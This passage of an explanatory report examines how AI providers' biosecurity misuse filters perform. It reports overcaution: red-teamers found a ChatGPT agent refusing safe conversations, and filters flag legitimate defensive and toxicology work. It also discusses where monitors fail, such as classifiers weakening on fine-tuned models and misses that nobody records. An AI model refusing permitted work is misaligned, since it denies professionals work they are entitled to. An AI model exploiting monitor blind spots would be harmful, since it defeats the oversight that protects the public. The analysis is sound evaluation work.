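Biologists who tested ChatGPT agent also complained about wrongful refusals. Sixteen red-teamers with relevant doctorates made 179 submissions to OpenAI, and 25 of those submissions were reports that the system had been too cautious in a safe conversation. The red-teamers chose what to submit, so these figures don't show how often the system is too cautious, but they thought the wrongful refusals were worth reporting even though their job was to find dangerous answers.

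Flags may also accumulate against such users' accounts. OpenAI admits that acting against whole accounts is a blunt measure in a field where the same work can serve attackers and defenders, and that its automated systems may flag valuable defensive work. It directs affected users to the verified-access programs.

### Models that customers have tuned

A host can run the same text classifier on the outputs of a customer's fine-tuned model as on those of the original, but it may not work equally well on both. OpenAI's description of the test set for Astra's misuse monitors gives no separate result for customer-tuned models, and neither do Anthropic's posts on Fable 5's filters. The two companies or other hosts may still have run such tests.

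A classifier that works on one model may also work on similar ones. Cunningham and colleagues compared a system guarding Claude Sonnet 3.7 with another guarding Claude Opus 4. They argued that the difference between the models hardly affected the result, because earlier work had found that robustness depended mainly on the classifier. But both models are general-purpose and come from the company that built the classifiers, and a model tuned on a customer's laboratory notes may write very differently from either.

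Activation classifiers, like other probes, need to be rechecked after the underlying model is fine-tuned. OpenAI trains and tunes them separately for each of its models, but a host with thousands of fine-tuned models could hardly do the same. It would have to find out how much a model can change before the classifier stops working, or use classifiers that read text instead.

A host could test the text classifier with fairly little effort. It would collect hazardous and legitimate answers to the same questions from the original model and several tuned versions, all in plain language, and compare the classifier's recall at the same false-positive rate. Lower recall on the tuned models' answers would suggest a wider expertise gap, because none of the answers were disguised.

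False alarms could be the more immediate problem. If a toxicology company tunes a model for its own staff, nearly all the traffic comes from the profession that a general filter wrongly blocks most often. The host could verify the company and loosen the filter, but many tuned models are built into products that have their own users. OpenAI lets companies whose software uses its models through its API attach an identifier for each end user. OpenAI can then act against one person without cutting off the whole product, but the identifier doesn't show whether that person is a toxicologist.

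### Misses that nobody records

The logs don't show which content a filter missed, but providers find some misses in other ways. OpenAI's process for ChatGPT agent included watching social media, rewarding outsiders who reported jailbreaks and searching production traffic for them. The monitor's test set included jailbreaks that an earlier version had failed to catch. This is good practice, but it adds only the misses that someone noticed to the test set. If some virology content is too obscure for both the classifier and the people and models checking its mistakes, the test set will not include it, and the published recall will be too high.

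A filter's flag rate can fall because it has learned to distinguish lessons from laboratory protocols or because it has become worse at recognizing protocols. Cunningham and colleagues could rule out a severe loss of detection because they also paid red-teamers to attack the system. For the 85% and 60% reductions on Fable, Anthropic reports that it checked or stress-tested the new safeguards, but it doesn't publish recall before and after the changes.

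Nearly all these figures come from the companies that sell the models, and most outside assessments also reach the public through them. OpenAI published SecureBio's results, and Anthropic reported that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation agree the company's safeguards are "extraordinarily strong". An outsider can measure false alarms with exam questions, as the test of Fable 5 did, but measuring recall requires sending hazardous requests. Those requests can have consequences for the sender's account, as OpenAI's trial with its own red-teamers showed.

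Privacy arrangements may make misses even harder to find. Under a system Anthropic is introducing for large customers, conversations stay on the customer's own cloud infrastructure, and by default the customer does any human review. Anthropic says its safeguards can still detect misuse there. But a bank or a drug company reviewing its own flags has no particular reason to search its unflagged conversations for dangerous biology, and may not have anyone who would recognize it.
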